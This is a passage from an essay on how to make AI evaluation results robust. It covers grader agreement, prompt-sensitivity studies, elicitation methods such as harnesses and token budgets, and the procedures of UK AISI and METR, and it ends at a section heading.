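Agreement between several different methods supports a result because the methods are unlikely to all produce the same error, but they can share a source of error. Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, describes how scientists "triangulate" on a result to separate the real from the illusory, and notes that this requires methods that are at least partly independent. Stegenga and Menon, in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, distinguish methods that rely on different materials, assumptions or theories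 from methods whose results are probabilistically independent. They show that differences in materials or assumptions are not enough to ensure that agreement adds support, and that such methods can even support a hypothesis less together than one of them does alone.

Suppose two graders each accept 90 of every 100 good repairs and 20 of every 100 bad ones. One acceptance multiplies the odds that a repair is good by 90/20, or 4.5. The effect of two acceptances depends on how the graders' errors overlap.

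| Graders' errors | Good repairs both accept | Bad repairs both accept | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 81 | 4 | × 20.25 |
| Identical | 90 | 20 | × 4.5 |
| On different good repairs but the same bad ones | 80 | 20 | × 4 |

If the errors are identical, the second grader adds no evidence. In the last row, two acceptances are weaker evidence than one. The graders in that row could be a program that runs tests and a language model that reads the code. They work in very different ways, but both might accept the same 20 repairs that handle only the most common dates.

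In other work, Jacob Stegenga points to the opposite problem, that different methods often give conflicting results and scientists have no agreed rule for weighing them. Suppose the tests give a score of 62% and experienced programmers 45%. Neither method produced the average of 53.5%, and trusting the better grader requires knowing which one is better.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* describes a general version of this difficulty, which the sociologist Harry Collins called the experimenter's regress. To know whether a result is correct, scientists must know whether the apparatus works, but to know that, they must know whether it gives correct results. Collins's main example was the dispute over attempts to detect gravitational waves in the 1970s. He thought social factors, such as careers and the interests of the scientific community, ended such disputes.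 The physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin replied that scientists can settle them by reasoned judgment, for example by calibrating the apparatus and eliminating possible sources of error.

Franklin's reply works fairly well for graders, because an evaluator can give each one a set of repairs already known to be good or bad. It works less well for prompts, because when a model fails under a new wording, the score alone can't show whether the wording changed the task or the model's skill is fragile. An evaluator who discards wordings because the model did badly on them will always find that the model is robust. The evaluator has to decide whether to keep a wording based on the wording itself, and it is safest to decide before seeing the score.

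Invariance may also be only one part of objectivity. Douglas (2004), in *The Irreducible Complexity of Objectivity*, distinguishes eight senses of the word and argues that none is reducible to the others. A result has convergent objectivity if several routes lead to it, and manipulable objectivity if people can use it reliably to do something else. An investigator's reasoning has detached objectivity if wishes don't take the place of evidence. One kind can be present without another. Several laboratories might all get 62%, while the hotel chain can't use the figure to predict anything about its own repairs. A company might also run five sound evaluations but lack detached objectivity in publishing only the most flattering.

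Reutlinger, by contrast, wants a single account of scientific objectivity, though he concedes that some kinds, such as agreement among experts who assess published research, will be hard to fit into it. Evaluators don't need to settle this dispute. If Douglas is right, a result that holds under every admissible change warrants one kind of trust, and evaluators must check separately whether it warrants the other kinds.

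Douglas also distinguishes detachment from value-freedom, which she considers a mistaken ideal. Wanting a result to be true is not a reason to believe it, but investigators may treat some errors as worse than others. An evaluator can therefore reasonably accept less variation in a test of weapons knowledge than in a test of a coding assistant.

### Scores that depend on the prompt

There can be an objective fact about how well a model repairs code even if its score changes with the prompt, as it did for the model that succeeded in 90% of trials with the curt prompt and 45% with the complaint. On a simple reading of Nozick, there would be no such fact, because the score is not invariant. McGinn's objection to Nozick's use of relativity theory shows why that reading is wrong. In relativity theory, an object's length depends on the observer's frame of reference, which is roughly the observer's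 state of motion, but it doesn't depend on anyone's mind, and anyone can check it.

Halvorson (2022), in *Objective Description in Physics*, gives the example of a boat that is stationary according to a passenger and moving east at four knots according to someone on the shore. Both descriptions are correct relative to their frames. In another of his examples, an observer in a passing spaceship measures a metre stick as half a metre long. The measured length is

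L = L₀√(1 − v²/c²),

where L₀ is the length for someone holding the stick, v is the speed of the spaceship and c is the speed of light. A measurement of half a metre means that the spaceship is travelling at about 87% of the speed of light. Halvorson rejects the ideal of a description from no perspective at all. He thinks that objectivity lies in having correct standards for translating one observer's description into another's.

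A statement that gives both success rates, each with its prompt, can be objective in the same way. The prompt is part of the claim, so the claim does not have to hold for other prompts. It still has to hold for other evaluators and, unless it names the grader, for other graders. The same applies to a claim about what a model can do. If the model succeeds with only one setup in twelve, the finding that it can do the task is objective as long as other evaluators who use that setup also succeed.

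The comparison with physics is limited because the formula for length gives the stick's length at any speed, including speeds at which nobody has measured it, while evaluators have no comparable law for prompts. The scores of 90% and 45% can't be used to calculate the score under a third wording. To make a claim that extends beyond these two prompts, the evaluator has to test a sample of wordings from the population the claim describes.

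### Writing down the range before testing

These arguments suggest a procedure for setting the range of conditions before the scored runs begin. Suppose the claim is that a model repairs at least 55% of the faults that a hotel chain's staff report.

1. Write the claim in full, including who will use the model, for what and at what cost. The chain's claim might specify reports in English and a limit of $2 per fault. These conditions stay fixed during testing.
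2. For every other facet, list the options that the claim should cover. The chain could take wordings from old support tickets, the two harnesses that its engineers might install, and the graders that it would trust. For a claim about misuse, people who know how attackers work should help to write the list.
3. Remove any option that changes the task, and record the reason. Someone who has not seen any scores should make this decision.
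4. Next to each remaining option, write the rival explanation of a good score that it would test. Remove options that test nothing new. If a plausible explanation has no option to test it, add one.
5. Record what the options have in common. Two graders built on the same language model may share most of their errors, so their agreement deserves little extra weight.
6. Set the margin, and decide what to report if the score varies by more. The chain might choose five points and ask for a separate score for each type of wording if the difference is larger. Decide also what would invalidate a run, such as a leaked answer or a broken tool, and apply the rule to high and low scores alike.
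7. Date the document and give a copy to someone outside the team. If the evaluator changes the range later, the report should give the reason and the results under both versions.

A developer that chooses the range of conditions for evaluating its own model has an interest in keeping that range narrow. When the claim is meant for a buyer or regulator, they should therefore choose the range, or at least approve it. A narrow range is acceptable if the claim is equally narrow.

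Evaluators will often need trial runs to find out which changes matter, and they should run them on separate items so that the scored items remain a fair test. If the trials show that the front desk's complaint halves the score, the evaluator may restrict the claim to curt prompts. The narrower claim may well be true, but it no longer covers a hotel chain whose staff write complaints.

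## Testing a result across prompts

The prompt is usually the easiest facet to vary, because a new wording needs no new items, tools or staff. Once the range of conditions is set, the evaluator collects or generates prompt variants within it and checks that each keeps the task the same. The evaluator then runs every variant on every item and summarises the scores with a statistic chosen before the runs.

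### Making variants and checking them

If the claim is about real users, their own messages, such as the hotel chain's support tickets, make the best variants. If there are no such messages, a language model can write the variants. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) used an OpenAI model to produce an average of more than 200 instructions per task. The model wrote some by rephrasing an existing instruction and others by first describing the task and then working from that description. An annotator read them all and accepted 90% of those for a set of simple word puzzles and 84% of those for a set of harder reasoning tasks.

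A model told only to rephrase a question may produce many near-copies, so it helps to specify the kinds of change wanted. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) lists several for a reading test, such as making the question more concise, changing its grammatical structure, or moving the words that indicate the type of answer towards the start. A model then checks, under a separate prompt, whether the old and new questions have exactly the same answer in the passage. Turning a multiple-choice question into an open-ended one goes beyond rewording and is better treated as a change of elicitation method.

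*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) describes an unusually careful check that changing a prompt preserves the answer and the information needed to reach it. For the four riskiest changes (typos, deleted function words, merged words and split words), three experts labelled 35 examples from each benchmark. A language model judged 2,400 examples and found five failures, or 0.2%. The failures had recognisable causes, such as splitting "greater than", which can change the logic of a question, or deleting "of", which can make a quantity ambiguous.

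Unless someone checks that a reworded question keeps its meaning, an error in the rewording can look like a weakness in the model. Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, had a language model replace words with synonyms in MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. The accuracy of 23 models fell by an average of 7.72 percentage points. Changing the sentence structure but keeping the words lowered accuracy by only 1.64 points. Kostić and colleagues conclude that models rely more on familiar words than on abstract grammar.

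Their own example gives reason to doubt that the rewriting changed only the vocabulary. In a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, the rewriting model changed the correct option from "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities", although it had been instructed to keep specialist terms. The question now tests whether a model can recognise a paraphrase of the theory's name, rather than whether it knows the name itself. In addition, all eleven models that scored above 75% on the original questions lost between 8.3 and 9.7 points, as one would expect if the rewriting had spoiled roughly the same questions for all of them. The 7.72-point loss is therefore best read as an upper limit on the effect of changing vocabulary alone.

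Mizrahi and colleagues think manual checking may be unnecessary, because removing the invalid instructions hardly changed their rankings of models. That is reasonable for a ranking based on about 200 instructions. An evaluator with five variants should still read them all, since one bad variant would supply a fifth of the data.

### Crossing the variants with the items

Each prompt variant should be tested on the same items. If the curt prompt were used for half of the 200 faults and the front desk's complaint for the other half, a difference in score might only mean that one half was harder. Testing five variants on all 200 faults takes 1,000 runs. Repeating some of those runs shows how often the answer changes with the same prompt.

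The results form a grid, with a row for each item and a column for each prompt. The column averages show whether the score is steady across prompts, and the rows show whether the model succeeds on the same items each time. A model could score 62% under every prompt but repair a different set of faults under each.

Romanou and colleagues separate the two by splitting the variance of the individual results Y, each of which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

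Var(Y) = variance between the items' success rates + average variance within an item across prompts.

Suppose a model repairs two faults under every prompt, a third under none, and a fourth under half of them. Its overall success rate is 0.625, so the total variance is 0.625 × 0.375 = 0.234. Only the fourth fault's result varies with the prompt. Its variance is 0.25, which averages to 0.0625 over the four faults. Changing the prompt therefore accounts for 27% of the total variance.

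A hotel chain that wants to know how many faults a model will repair can rely on the column averages, but someone who needs to know whether the model will always refuse a particular dangerous request has to look along that request's row.

### Choosing a summary before seeing the scores

Suppose model A scores 71, 70, 69, 72 and 68 on five prompts, and model B scores 80, 62, 75, 58 and 70 on the same five.

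| Summary | Model A | Model B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 70 | 69 | A |
| Median | 70 | 70 | Neither |
| Best | 72 | 80 | B |
| Worst | 68 | 58 | A |
| Spread (best minus worst) | 4 | 22 | A is steadier |
| Prompts on which it leads | 2 | 3 | B |

An evaluator who picked the summary after seeing the scores could truthfully announce either winner. The choice of summary should depend on the claim. Mizrahi and colleagues recommend the best score to a company that will build one fixed prompt into its product, because the company can choose the prompt that suits its model. That company should prefer B. They recommend the mean to a developer announcing a new general-purpose model. The worst score matters most when users write their own prompts and a failure has serious consequences.

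For products such as chatbots, Mizrahi and colleagues also propose a combined score, calculated by multiplying the best score by 1 − (best − mean). A gets 0.72 × 0.98 = 0.706 and B gets 0.80 × 0.89 = 0.712. B scores slightly higher even though some of its users would get 58%, so it seems safer to publish the separate figures than the combined score.

None of these summaries supports the general claim that one model is better than the other, since the order reverses between prompts. A's one-point lead on the mean is also weak evidence about other prompts. The difference between the models varies so much across the five prompts that the lead has a standard error of about 4.3 points.

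The best and worst scores also partly reflect chance. If a model's true success rate were 70% under all five prompts, and the evaluator tested each prompt on a separate set of 200 items, the best score would average about 74% and the worst about 66%. Testing every prompt on the same items reduces this effect but doesn't remove it, so the prompt with the best score, like any setup picked from many, needs a rerun on new items.

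Another drawback of the spread is that it grows with the number of prompts. If scores follow a bell curve, the expected gap between best and worst is about 2.3 standard deviations for five prompts, 3.1 for ten and 5.0 for a hundred. The standard deviation is therefore a better measure for comparing studies that used different numbers of prompts.

### The early evidence

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) gives the best-known figure for how much prompt formatting can change a result. The study varied only formatting, such as capital letters, spacing, separators and numbering style, and kept the instructions and worked examples fixed. It used ten randomly drawn formats for each of 53 tasks. The largest difference between equivalent formats was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B, a small open model. The median spread was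 7.5 points, which is a better guide to how much formatting would have affected an ordinary evaluation.

Formatting could also change which model scored higher. When one of two LLaMA-2 models led by at least two points under one format, the other led by at least two points under a second format about 14% of the time. In three quarters of those reversals, both leads were statistically significant.

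Mizrahi and colleagues varied the wording of the instructions instead, across 20 models, 39 tasks and about 6.5 million test instances. Tiny edits had large and inconsistent effects. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" raised one model's average score by 46 points and lowered that of a smaller model from the same family by 28. In 15 of 25 tasks, they found a pair of valid instructions under which the models ranked in largely opposite orders. On a rhyming task, one model scored 74% with its best instruction but averaged 17% across all instructions, so a report that used only one instruction could have rated it as either good or very poor at rhyming.

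Testing this many prompts is expensive. A hundred prompts on 200 items would take 20,000 runs. Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, cut the cost with a method called PromptEval, which runs a small part of the grid and estimates the rest. It uses a close relative of the formula for capability from educational testing:

P(success) = σ(θ − β),

where θ now measures how helpful the prompt is and β how hard the item is. The sampling is balanced, so that every prompt meets about the same number of items and every item about the same number of prompts. On MMLU, Polo and colleagues could estimate the distribution of scores over 100 prompts accurately for the price of two ordinary single-prompt evaluations.

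With 200 items, that budget would be 400 runs, or four items per prompt. Suppose the model succeeds on three of the four for one prompt, and the fitted formula predicts a 66% success rate on the other 196. The estimated score for that prompt is (3 + 0.66 × 196)/200 = 66.2%. Nearly all of this estimate comes from the formula, which in its basic form assumes that a prompt that helps on one item helps on every item. A complaint that mentions dates might help with booking faults but mislead the model on other faults, and the formula would not capture this difference. The evaluator could check the estimates by running a few prompts on all 200 items.

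Polo and colleagues report quantiles instead of the best and worst scores. They interpret the 95% quantile as the score an expert prompt writer could achieve, the median as typical performance, and the 5% quantile as the score an unskilled user might get. Unlike the spread between the best and worst scores, these quantiles don't automatically grow as the evaluator adds prompts.

### Newer models

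Romanou and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on eight benchmarks. Newer models had overtaken these two by the time the paper appeared in October 2026. For four of the models, the table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell from the original prompt to the lowest-scoring variant of each kind, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Model | Typos, spacing and other word-level changes | Padding with extra characters | Added context, such as a persona | Paraphrases |
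|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Most of the models lost little performance when prompts were paraphrased, but they lost more when the text was visibly damaged. However, the typos were heavy, since each word had a 50% chance of being selected for one by default. Few hotel receptionists make that many typos, so a claim about a hotel chain would need a test with fewer. The results also show the worst case within each kind of change, and an average over the variants would show smaller losses.

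A single change to the prompt altered the order of the six open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) in 63% of cases. That figure counts even a swap between two nearly equal models, so the rank correlations are more informative. They ranged from about 0.63 for some kinds of padding to 0.96 for split words or extra spaces when the prompts included worked examples.

Prompt changes accounted for about half of the variance in most open-weight models and more than a quarter in the commercial ones. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so these figures include some chance variation between runs, and they treat the figures as upper bounds. Asking Claude Opus 4.5 to reason step by step raised its accuracy, but its average loss from the worst word-level changes fell only from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

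Developers can also try to make models less sensitive to the prompt. *When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk et al., 2025) compares four ways of doing this on 52 tasks. If one of these methods makes a score steadier, that score describes the model used with that method.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) sets a stricter standard for more recent models. Its 544 questions are easy for people and come in families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The same five averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated runs and the variants in a family. All five solved every family at least once in four tries, so the failures were lapses rather than missing abilities.

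Part of the fall would occur even if wording had no effect, because a model with an independent 97% chance of success on each attempt would get four in a row right only 89% of the time. Kelly and colleagues also kept only starting questions on which at least one of five models had failed in four tries, so the rate of lapses on simple questions in general is probably lower than they found. Their result still shows that a high average can hide such lapses. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

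### Is the sensitivity real?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from rigid scoring. Many benchmarks compare the probabilities a model assigns to the answer options, or search its reply for an exact string. A model that gives the right answer in an unexpected form can then lose the point. A new prompt often changes the form of the answer, so the score can fall even when the answer is still right.

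One study ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates and scored the answers both by the usual rules and with a language model that judged their meaning. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of the model Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% under the usual rules, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the language-model grader, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points, and the average correlation between the rankings that different templates gave for four open models rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On a mathematics benchmark, a program that recognised equivalent expressions gave equally stable results, so the remedy doesn't have to be a language model.

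This is strong evidence against taking the early figures at face value. Sclar and colleagues scored by answer probabilities, and Mizrahi and colleagues used exact string matching for many of their tasks. *Brittlebench* asks for the letter of the answer in its multiple-choice prompts, so some of the losses it reports may also come from answers in the wrong format.

Some sensitivity to the template remains in Hua and colleagues' own data. Human annotators graded the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, with each question asked under all 12 templates. For 27% of the questions, the model was right under some templates and wrong under others. The figure was 48% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Hua and colleagues describe these results as high agreement, which is accurate for the average score because gains on some questions offset losses on others. But a 27% chance that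 the verdict depends on the template is large for a claim about any single question.

The high figure for GPQA fits a second argument, that models are unstable mainly on tasks they haven't mastered. In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) tested nine open models on 100 examples from each of six datasets. They ran each example in 24 configurations that varied the wording, the worked examples, the temperature and stray characters, and counted it as robust only if the model gave the same answer in all 24. Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in this measure of robustness.

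Accuracy and consistency are partly linked by necessity, since a model that is always right always gives the same answer. But the models were much more consistent than their accuracy alone would explain. When classifying film reviews as positive or negative, they were 95% to 97% accurate and gave the same answer in all configurations for 81% to 94% of reviews. If they had made errors at the same rate but independently across configurations, their answers would have been consistent for only 33% to 54% of reviews.

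Ashury-Tahan and colleagues infer that researchers could spend less effort on measuring robustness because it will improve as models do, but this seems premature for evaluators. A test is most useful when models get middling scores on it, and those are the tasks on which their answers are least stable. A model that repairs 62% of faults has a score in this middle range. Competence also predicts consistency only imperfectly. On one reading test, two models differed by one point in accuracy, yet one was consistent on 78% of the examples and the other on 56%.

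Questions about values and beliefs are harder to fit into either argument. They have no correct answers, so a model can't become consistent by learning them. In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) compared three factual datasets with three surveys of political and social values, using models from four families. For each question, they calculated the share of prompt variants that produced the model's most frequent answer. They set the temperature to zero and converted equivalent labels, such as "1" and "A", to a common form before comparing answers.

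| Change to the prompt | Factual questions | Value questions |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the options | 0.485 | 0.328 |
| Formatting | 0.873 | 0.743 |
| Option labels | 0.827 | 0.771 |
| Paraphrase | 0.938 | 0.888 |
| Synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 |
| Average over all changes | 0.849 | 0.787 |

The overall gap is modest, at about six points. Synonyms barely changed it, but the order of the options had a large effect. When the options were reordered, the most frequent answer to a value question appeared in only a third of the variants. The figure for factual questions, 0.485, is also surprisingly low given how steady the same models were under most other changes, so this part of the result is worth replicating. Even the smaller effects matter for a claim about values, because each changed answer changes the opinion a report would attribute to the model.

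These findings are mostly compatible. Hua and colleagues are right that an average score on factual questions can be steady across prompts if the scoring recognises correct answers in any form. Individual answers still change, mostly on tasks that are hard for the model, and the way a survey presents its options can change the values a model appears to hold.

### How many variants to use

If Hua and colleagues are right, an evaluator should check the scoring rule first, because if the rule is too rigid, adding prompts only measures more precisely how rigid it is. Two or three deliberately different formats are enough for this check. If a person reading the rejected answers would accept many of them, the scoring rule should be fixed before the main test.

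After that, about a dozen varied prompts are a reasonable default for an average score on factual questions. On ARC-Challenge, Hua and colleagues got closely matching results from 12 templates and from more than 100. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues' results suggest that three to five prompts may be enough where the model scores above 95%, and that the evaluator should reserve larger sets for tasks with middling scores. Once a trial has shown how much scores vary between prompts, the evaluator can calculate how many are needed for a given margin of error.

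Value questions need more variants, and the extra ones should mainly change how the options appear. Rotating a list of four options puts each option in each position once, so a dozen wordings would give 48 variants of every question. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of 42 questions about subjects such as human nature, uses a method that needs fewer calls. It reshuffles the options on every call, so that no single ordering decides the result. However, the survey sends the same system prompt (the standing instructions to the model) with every question, so it doesn't test whether the wording of those instructions affects the answers.

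Claims about the worst case need the most prompts. Five prompts drawn at random have a 23% chance of including any from the worst 5% of the range. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 60 prompts, as with the 60 failed setups. PromptEval can make a sample of this size practical. However, random sampling suits claims about ordinary users better than claims about safeguards, because attackers don't choose their prompts at random.

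## Testing a result across elicitation methods

Rewording a prompt doesn't change the model's tools, time or number of tries, so a result that holds across a dozen prompts may still change when the model can run its own code or work for ten times as long. Evaluators vary these conditions through elicitation, using seven main methods.

| Lever | What the evaluator changes | Example with the hotel faults |
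|---|---|---|
| Prompt optimisation | Instructions and advice on strategy | Asking the model to list possible causes before it edits |
| Reasoning effort | How long the model works before answering | Moving the setting from low to high |
| Tools | What the model can use | A Python interpreter that runs the function |
| Harness | The control loop, memory and division of labour | A second copy of the model reviews each repair |
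| Token budget | How much text the model may process | 10 million tokens instead of 1 million |
| Repeated attempts | The number of tries and how to choose among them | Five repairs, with tests to pick the best |
| Fine-tuning | The model's weights | Further training on repairs of other faults |

Fine-tuning is the only elicitation method that changes the model itself. A score from a fine-tuned model is evidence of what someone able to retrain the model could get from it, and is of little use to the hotel chain unless the chain plans to fine-tune the model too.

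AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, which summarises the checklist the British institute's researchers follow, cites research in which elicitation helped as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. Elicitation choices also interact. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on long cyber tasks when the harness used compaction, which preserves important context as a run gets longer, usually by summarising earlier steps. Without compaction, a larger budget might have added little, and an evaluator who varied one setting at a time could have concluded that the budget didn't matter.

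### From a baseline to a final run

The checklist at UK AISI asks for a baseline, a pilot study and a planned analysis. METR (2024), a research group that tests models for dangerous autonomous abilities, has guidelines on how to treat failures. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science added advice on dividing up the items. It wrote for simpler tests than long tasks with tools, but considers many of its practices suitable for those too. The three documents combine into one procedure:

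1. Run a plain setup and record the score as a baseline. If it differs greatly from the developer's published score, find out why, since the provider may be serving a degraded version of the model.
2. Pilot the evaluation on two to five items and read the full transcripts.
3. Tune the levers on a separate, larger set of items. Log each change, the reason for it and its effect, including the changes that didn't help.
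4. After each round, read the failures, sort them by cause and fix what can be fixed.
5. Freeze the setup. Run it several times per item on items that nobody looked at during tuning.

METR sorts failures by how easily someone could remove them. A spurious failure has little to do with the underlying ability, and a single fix for it works on nearly every task. For example, the harness may cut off the end of the instructions, or the model may submit an unchecked answer with most of its budget unused. A real failure has no obvious fix, as when the model misunderstands a difficult technical idea. A trade-off is a failure whose fix would worsen performance elsewhere. For example, a model that checks every line may run out of tokens, but telling it to check less could cause errors in other tasks.

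Sorting failures this way also separates elicitation from giving away the answer. METR treats a failure caused by a missing fact as spurious if adding the same text to every prompt would supply that fact, such as today's date or an explanation of the tools. A failure that needs a task-specific hint doesn't count as spurious. The evaluator may therefore tell the model how to run the tests, but not that the hotel function treats the day of departure as occupied.

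METR's rule on spurious failures is more questionable. It says evaluators should correct these failures even in the final run, either by fixing the problem and continuing or by counting the run as a success. Suppose the model repaired 31 of 50 faults and four of the 19 failures were crashes. Counting the crashes as successes would raise the score from 62% to 70%. Rerunning them would raise it to about 67% on average, if the model succeeds on those four at its usual rate. METR designed the rule to avoid underestimating a dangerous model, and its *Resources* concedes that misclassified failures can lead to an overestimate. A developer advertising a coding assistant benefits from an overestimate, so a claim meant for buyers should use the score from reruns.

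METR called its recommendations "reasoned guesses" and had not yet run a full evaluation that followed them. It hoped a small, experienced team could complete the work within a month.

### Why the final items must be new

Suppose an evaluator tries ten setups on 200 items, and each setup has a true success rate of 50%. Each score has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/200), or 3.5 percentage points. The highest of ten independent draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard errors above the mean, so the top-scoring setup will average about 55.4%, although it is no better than the others. With 100 setups, the top score would average about 59%.

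Those figures assume independent errors, but testing all ten setups on the same 200 items makes the errors correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, the excess falls to about 3.8 points, which is still larger than the three-point margin in the earlier example of robustness.

Running the winner on new items removes this bias, because luck on the old items doesn't carry over. It also shows whether the setup is overfitted to its tuning tasks. METR treats a much higher score on the tuning set than on the final set as a warning, and suggests testing a less heavily tuned version to see whether the extra tuning has made the model worse.

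After the pilot items are set aside, the International Network suggests using 70–80% of the remaining items for tuning and 20–30% for the final evaluation. For the 200 faults, that could mean 4 for the pilot, 147 for tuning and 49 for the final run. A score of 62% on 49 items has a 95% interval of about 14 points either way, so the evaluator could barely distinguish it from 50%. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute size of the tuning set matters more. An evaluator with only a few setups to compare could tune on 60 faults and keep 136 for the final run, which narrows the interval to about 8 points either way. If the faults come from 20 programs, all faults from the same program should go into the same set. Otherwise the evaluator may tune the setup to quirks of a program that reappears in the final run.

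### What a larger budget buys

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested models with token budgets far beyond the usual limits. Its main experiment ran six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. Every model used the same simple harness, which alternated reasoning with action, included compaction and allowed up to 999 submissions per run. Each model tried each task five times without being told whether its submissions were right, and five times with that feedback. Earlier UK AISI data on two sets of cyber tasks brought the totals to 12 models and seven benchmarks.

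The table shows the average gain between the usual published budget (or its upper end, if it is a range) and the largest budget in the study. The budgets grew by very different factors, so the last column gives the gain per tenfold increase in budget.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
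| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

McFadyen and colleagues say that both software benchmarks had little headroom beyond typical budgets. For TerminalBench, this is true only because the budget rose by just 37%. All six models were still improving when the tokens ran out.

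To decide whether a curve had levelled off, they measured its slope over the last doubling of the budget:

g = (score at the cap − score at half the cap)/log₁₀ 2.

A curve counted as nearly flat if g was below one point per tenfold increase, meaning the last doubling added less than 0.3 points. On HealthBench, every model levelled off within the usual budget. FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro gave mixed results. The threshold is strict for a small benchmark. FrontierMath had only 12 tasks, or 60 runs per model under each feedback condition, so one late success was enough to make a curve count as rising.

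Performance on cyber tasks showed the most persistent growth as token budgets rose. On a set of 71 short challenges, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated attack, three of five models were still improving at 100 million. Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off because the task seemed beyond it, and Mythos Preview because it already completed most of the steps. OpenAI cites a UK AISI evaluation on simulated networks in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no levelling off. The 59% is a maximum and shouldn't be read as typical. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of its tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An average run at the higher limit cost around $10.

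How a model uses its budget also affects its score. McFadyen and colleagues found that allowing repeated submissions raised scores by 6 to 17 points, but they gave credit if any submission was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmission added 25 points when the model received feedback on whether each answer was correct and 9 when it didn't. A hotel chain with good tests can give that feedback, but someone asking an expert question usually can't because they don't know the answer.

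A flat curve can also hide gains from using the same tokens differently. On HealthBench, longer runs barely helped, but splitting the largest budget among ten separate runs raised the share of tasks with at least one answer above the study's median score from 50% to 78%. Some of this gain comes from giving the model ten chances, and a user would benefit only if they could recognise the best answer.

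### Why fixed budgets understate newer models

AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that cyber and software tasks require more tokens the longer they would take a skilled person. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. This barely lowers an older model's score, because it would have failed those tasks anyway, but a newer model that could have finished them also scores zero on them. The gap between the two models then looks smaller than it is.

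McFadyen and colleagues found this pattern when they broke the gains down by task. On all six benchmarks in this analysis, later models could solve more tasks in at least two of five runs. On five of the six, they also succeeded more consistently on the tasks they could solve. Token efficiency improved less uniformly. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while later ones generally kept improving.

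The token budget affects estimates of progress as well as individual scores. With 2.5 million tokens per task, UK AISI estimated that the best models had an 80% chance of completing cyber tasks that take a person about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, the estimate rose to 14 hours. The trend among the best models of the previous year was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget. The 2.5-million-token estimates remain valid for that budget, but using them to measure progress in general would understate its speed.

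### Three harnesses on GAIA

The GAIA benchmark tests general assistants with questions that require web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) gave 139 of these questions to five models, three times each, in three harnesses. One harness was a simple loop of reasoning and action, another divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third had the model write a complete plan and then carry it out.

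On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% in the simple loop and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. That 28-point gap excludes runs spoiled by a software fault that affected Anthropic's models. If those runs count as failures, the gap between the best and worst harness is 14 points. GPT-5.5's gap was only 6 points.

These gaps are large enough to reverse a ranking. The published differences imply that GPT-5.5 led Opus by about 20 points in the simple loop and trailed it by about 6 with the planner, actor and rater. Because some runs were excluded, the two models didn't face exactly the same mix of questions, but any claim that one is better at GAIA still needs to specify the harness.

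Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the harness. Among Anthropic's models, this held on the easier questions, where the gap fell from 25 points for Haiku, the smallest model, to 3 for Opus. But on the harder questions, the gap was 26 points for Haiku, 22 for Sonnet and 28 for Opus. No harness was best for every model. Planning first gave Gemini 3.1 Pro its highest score on the harder questions, 86%, but Haiku scored only 23% that way on the easier ones.

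The control loop may not account for all 28 points. The simple loop came with a different web tool and no text editor, and the two harnesses that shared a set of tools had nearly equal estimated effects for Opus, so much of the gap could be due to the tools. Starace also switched off every model's reasoning mode to save money, which may have made a written plan more useful than it would normally be. All of these factors belong to the setup, so it doesn't matter which of them was responsible when deciding whether 56% is a property of Opus.

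### A harness that removed the answer options

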